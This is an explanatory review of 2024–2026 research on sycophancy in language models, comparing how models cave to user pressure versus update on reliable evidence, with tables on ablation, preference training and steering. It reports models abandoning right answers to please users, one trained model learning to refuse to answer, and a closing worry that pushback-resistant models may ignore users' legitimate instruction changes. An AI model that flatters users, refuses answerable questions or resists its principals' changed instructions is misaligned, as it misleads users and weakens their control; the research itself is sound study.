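The private-grader test is weaker evidence against this account than it may seem. It counts against the explanation that the model adjusts its answers according to who is watching. But training on ratings could also have given the model a fixed habit of overweighting what users say, which would affect its answers whoever was watching. Both conditions also included instructions that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have discouraged approval-seeking even when the user was watching.

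Both accounts can be partly right. Learned approval-seeking could explain why a user's claim sways models more than an acquaintance's, but it can't easily explain why a professor's claim sways them more than the user's. The professor's greater influence would be expected if models treat claims as evidence and give some too much weight. Flattery may be a separate problem. When Shapira and colleagues weakened two small models' tendency to accept users' factual claims, the models didn't consistently become less flattering about users' work or less approving of their personal judgments.

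### Steadier models also ignored good sources

To compare models, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had first got wrong, each paired with a suggestion of the right answer, which made up half of the set. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from trustworthy sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

Opus 5 would rank far ahead on a test of sycophancy alone, but it accepted at most about 54% of the right suggestions from trustworthy sources, and that assumes it rejected every wrong one. Sonnet 5 was much easier to sway, but it distinguished more between users and trustworthy sources, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5. The published rates combine right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well either model told them apart.

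A model that is more confident in its answers is less likely to change them, whoever is speaking, and this could explain the pattern across models. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without an instruction not to defer to users. The instruction mentioned only users, but it made models less likely to follow other sources too. For the four leading models, the declines in deference to users and to other sources had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For two small open models, which the researchers also steered, it was 0.90.

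Such instructions can have other drawbacks. One gently worded instruction asked Llama-3.1-8B to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. On one set of questions, the model then gave up 22% of its answers, down from 57%. But its accuracy on MMLU, where nobody was pushing back, also fell from 57% to 36%. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports a milder side effect in Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek models. An instruction against sycophancy reduced errors that matched the user's false belief by up to 6.5 points, but it sometimes made models say they were uncertain instead of giving the right answer.

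### Removing a thousand weights

To find out why the two behaviors move together, Shapira and colleagues looked at the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They took 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user and estimated what would happen if each weight were zero:

change in loss ≈ −w × slope of the loss with respect to w

The loss rises as an answer becomes less likely, so a large positive change in the loss marks a weight that supports giving in. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then set the 1,000 highest-ranked of the remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

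The share of its answers that Llama gave up then fell from 57% to 38% on new questions with familiar wording, and from 85% to 49% when the user objected after the answer. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing. Both models kept most of their general abilities and could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

But they also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table gives the average shift towards the suggested answer in log-odds, where a shift of 2.2 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to 90%.

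| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's wrong claim against a right answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| A reliable source's right claim against a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The operation reduced the harmful influence by 35% and the useful one by 53% in Llama, so it did more damage than good by this measure. In Qwen, it was at least somewhat selective, reducing the harmful influence by 42% and the useful one by 25%.

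The researchers also repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. Of the resulting 1,000 weights, 30% for Qwen and 39% for Llama were the same as before. A search based on plain factual recall shared only about 1%, so the overlap isn't an accident. But when they repeated the original search with fresh examples of giving in to users, 70% of the weights for Qwen and 85% for Llama reappeared. The two behaviors share some weights but depend on many different ones, so a remedy might affect only one of them.

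### Training against pushback

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist pushback. They then used four sets of questions to measure how often the models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. If a model's first answer was right, a user proposed a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right answer. In a third version, the user presented the same note as their own opinion.

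| Model before training | Cave rate | Updating rate, reference note | Updating rate, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 54% | 40% |

All four models gave the same note less weight when it came from the user. This agrees with the finding that models treat a user as a weaker source than a reference work.

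The researchers then used preference training, which gives a model pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs taught it to keep right answers under pushback, to update on evidence, or both. These are the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Questions | Caving, pushback training | Updating, pushback training | Caving, joint training | Updating, joint training |
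|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | −3.0 to +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 to +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 to +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 to −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 to +9.7 |
| AQuA (maths problems) | −25.9 | −53.2 to −18.3 | +11.1 | −0.2 to +7.3 |

(The ranges cover the two ways of presenting the note.)

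The cave rate can be misleading, as on EX-FEVER, where training against pushback reduced caving by 32.9 points but also reduced updating by around 50. On other questions from the same source, the untrained model corrected about 80% of its mistakes when it saw the reference note. If the untrained model did about as well here, the trained model corrected only about a quarter.

The same training improved both rates on PopQA, so the trade-off isn't universal. Across the four models, training against pushback reduced caving in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also reduced updating by at least one measure. Joint training reduced caving and improved both measures of updating in nine of the 16 combinations. It worked worst for Qwen3-8B, which had caved least before training and afterward caved more often on three of the four question sets.

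Ma and colleagues also looked for the internal components behind each behavior. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most important for caving were also among the 50 most important for updating. When the researchers averaged how each kind of feedback changed a model's internal activity, the two average changes pointed in similar directions. Their cosine was between 0.40 and 0.84, depending on the model and questions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

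This overlap may be partly an artefact. The researchers compared each kind of feedback with no second message at all, so their results could include effects that any follow-up message would have. A neutral message, such as a request to answer again, would have been a better comparison. In both searches, they also looked for components that change the balance between a right and a wrong answer, so both searches could find components that simply produce the answer.

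### When the training labels ignore reliability

A model can't learn to distinguish good sources from bad ones if its training data never reward the distinction. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that much of the training against sycophancy has this flaw. Its labels depend on the form of a message, such as whether it gives a reason, rather than the source's reliability.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on such data, gradually giving more weight to the examples that rewarded updating. The table shows how often the model behaved correctly.

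| Training | Holds against bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a source that is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| No weight on updating | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Medium weight (0.5) | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| High weight (2) | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Labels based on reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

Training with the flawed labels worked like the threshold in the first table. It made the model either stubborn or gullible, and removed some of its earlier ability to distinguish sources.

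For the last row, each source came with a stated accuracy, which determined the better reply. By the same Bayesian calculation as for Gemma's advisers, a model choosing between two options should switch to the source's answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own. If a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, a model that is 70% confident should switch, but one that is 80% confident should not. The model made the right choice in 84% of such cases after training, up from 64% before. Training it only to imitate the better replies, without comparing them with worse ones, gave 50%. The preference method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

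The trained model was still too cautious, typically requiring a source to be about 10 points more reliable than the rule specifies. It also relied on a source's own claim about its accuracy, even when a separate record contradicted that claim, so a source could gain influence by exaggerating. Most users also don't state how often they are right.

Mohsin and colleagues use separate rewards instead. Their main reward is higher when a model's reply under pressure agrees with the reply it gives to the same evidence without pressure. If the evidence changes, the reply it has to match changes too, so the model can't earn this reward by always giving the same answer. Other rewards penalise vague agreement and encourage the model to take the position that the evidence supports.

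After this training, pressure changed the replies of five open models less, and opposing evidence changed them more. For Mistral-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change due to pressure on factual questions fell from 0.049 to 0.032, and the difference due to evidence rose from 0.29 to 0.38. The same automatic scorer produced both the training rewards and these results, so the models may partly have learned to get high scores from it. On a separate sycophancy test, the training reduced the influence of a suggested wrong answer by up to 17 points.

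### Training on good and bad persuasion

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) drew its training data from arguments between two small models, which discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, one model wrote several alternative replies, such as a logical argument and an emotional appeal, or a receptive reply and a resistant one. The conversation continued separately from each alternative, forming a tree.

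Each reply earned one point if its answer was right, and its score also included all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers paired alternative replies from the same place in the tree and trained models to prefer the one with the higher score. The preferred reply sometimes resisted changing an answer and sometimes admitted an error. Pairs that favored resistance were more common, so the researchers removed some of them to balance the two kinds.

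| Model | Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | Resistance only | 65% | 22% |
| Mistral-7B | Balanced | 53% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance only | 55% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 62% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 55% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Resistance only | 51% | 14% |
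| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Balanced training clearly improved both the resistance and acceptance rates in the largest model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it more than doubled resistance and left acceptance about the same. In Mistral-7B, acceptance fell somewhat, but resistance rose much more.

The researchers also challenged the 70B model with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Its accuracy fell from 73% to 40% without training and stayed at 73% with balanced training. After training only on resistance, accuracy also barely changed, but it was about 44% both before and after the challenge. In some training runs, the model had learned to refuse to answer. Measuring only the change after the challenge would have made resistance-only training look successful.

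An analysis of the 8B model suggests how balanced training works. The model decided whether to switch answers mostly by comparing the probability it assigned to its own answer with the probability it assigned to the alternative. These two probabilities alone predicted about 96% of its decisions. This comparison works well when the model already gives the right answer a fair probability. It may work badly when good evidence supports an answer the model rates as unlikely, such as one about a recent event. The training and most of the tests also used trivia questions, which have short answers that are either right or wrong.

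### Steering while the model runs

A developer can also try to separate caving from updating without retraining the model. Ma and colleagues tried orthogonalised steering, which takes the direction in a model's activity linked to caving and removes the part that also points towards updating. Suppose each direction had two numbers instead of thousands, with caving at (1, 0) and updating at (0.6, 0.8). Removing the shared part from the caving direction leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the updating direction. Steering along this new direction shouldn't directly push the model towards or away from updating.

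The experiments covered 36 combinations of model, method and goal, all on TruthfulQA. The number that improved updating on both measures without increasing caving rose from 5 to 10. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best version reduced caving by 9.4 points and improved the two updating measures by 4.5 and 1.5 points. But the test set had only 120 questions, so the model caved five fewer times and corrected three more answers on one updating measure and one more on the other. With so many combinations and so few questions, some would appear to improve updating without increasing caving just by chance. For Gemma, steering without the correction gave the best result.

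*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for steering attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. The method first has the model copy out any text in which somebody claims to know the answer, and separately any relevant text from a supplied passage. As the model answers the question, the method weakens its attention to the claim and strengthens its attention to the passage.

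If some words have a share s of the attention, multiplying their weight by λ gives them a new share of

λs/[1 + (λ − 1)s]

Suppose a user's claim has 40% of the attention and the relevant words in the passage have 10%. Multiplying the claim's attention by 0.3 lowers its share to about 17% and raises the relevant words' share to 14%, because the shares must add up to 100%. The method can then raise the relevant words' share by up to 50 points, to 64%, which lowers the claim's share to 7%.

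He and colleagues tested this on five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. With the method, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user's wrong claim in 6.0% of cases, down from 24.5%, and followed the passage in 60.2%, up from 50.5%. Steering attention to the same number of randomly chosen words made the balance worse, so the choice of words matters.

In another version, the claim or passage came after the model had answered. The table gives the share of cases in which the model followed the passage minus the share in which it followed the user's wrong claim.

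| Model | Unchanged | Instruction | Orthogonalised steering | Attention steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25 | 38 | 30 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 39 | 13 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 21 | 7 | 27 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 37 | 57 | 37 | 60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37 | 69 | 41 | 75 |

Attention steering did best on every model, while orthogonalised steering added little. A plain instruction explaining the difference between supplied information and unsupported claims gave most of the improvement on the two largest models. The instruction is also much easier to use, since attention steering needs access to the model's internals.

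The benchmark can count a false answer as correct if the supplied passage supports it. In one example, the researchers edited a passage about the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame to support 1987 as the year the museum was built in Cleveland. The model's original answer was 1995, and the user says a professor gave the answer as 2010. The unchanged Qwen3.8-27B answered 2010, while the steered model answered September 1987, which the benchmark counts as correct. The method therefore sorts text by its form and doesn't check whether it is true, so it would also make the model more likely to accept a false document.

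The professor example also shows a disagreement about what a selective model should do. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a professor was a credible source whom a model had some reason to follow. Here, the user's report of a professor's answer counts as pressure. The benchmark also leaves out questions the model first got wrong, so it can't show whether the method makes a model ignore a user who is right.

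### Is the trade-off built in?

Any agent that can't perfectly distinguish evidence from pressure faces some trade-off, as in the first table, but it can reduce that trade-off by getting better at telling them apart. Results from balanced persuasion training and reliability labels both suggest that language models can improve at this, at least on narrow tasks.

The tests may also make the problem look worse than it is, because many give models little chance to think. Shapira and colleagues told the models to return only the letter of an option. Ma and colleagues' steering tests scored prepared answers without letting the model write its own. He and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning and limited written reasoning on multiple-choice questions to 400 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B often hit that limit before it stated an answer. When Lee gave small models room for full replies, the signs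 that a common tendency underlies caving and correcting disappeared.

More reasoning doesn't always help, though. In the study of Chinese models, it made the models retreat into uncertainty less often but didn't consistently prevent errors that matched the user's belief. Longer replies also don't remove the overlap in weights, although a model that reasons may depend less on the shared weights. Repeating the comparison of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with full reasoning would test more directly whether the trade-off comes mainly from cutting reasoning short. If it does, Opus 5 should accept many more good corrections without giving in to more bad ones.

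### What the tests leave out

These studies mostly present a single challenge, or a single claim alongside a single passage. But a user might paste in a page from one repair manual, then a contradictory page from another, then the first page again. Each page counts as evidence, so a model with a perfect updating rate could switch every time. The two-turn form of the attention method looks for evidence only in the newest message. It would favour whichever manual came last if used unchanged in a longer conversation, and could make the oscillation worse. A better test would use several contradictory sources over many turns and count how often a model returns to an abandoned answer without receiving new information.

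The tests also use questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on what the user wants. If a user asks for a text of 150 words and later for one of 300, the second request needs no evidence, because the user decides what the text is for. A model that has learned to discount unsupported statements might treat this change of mind as pressure and resist it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that resistance to persuasion could make models harder to control. To test for this, researchers could have a user make a false claim in one message and change the instructions in the next, then check whether the model rejects the claim but follows the new instructions.
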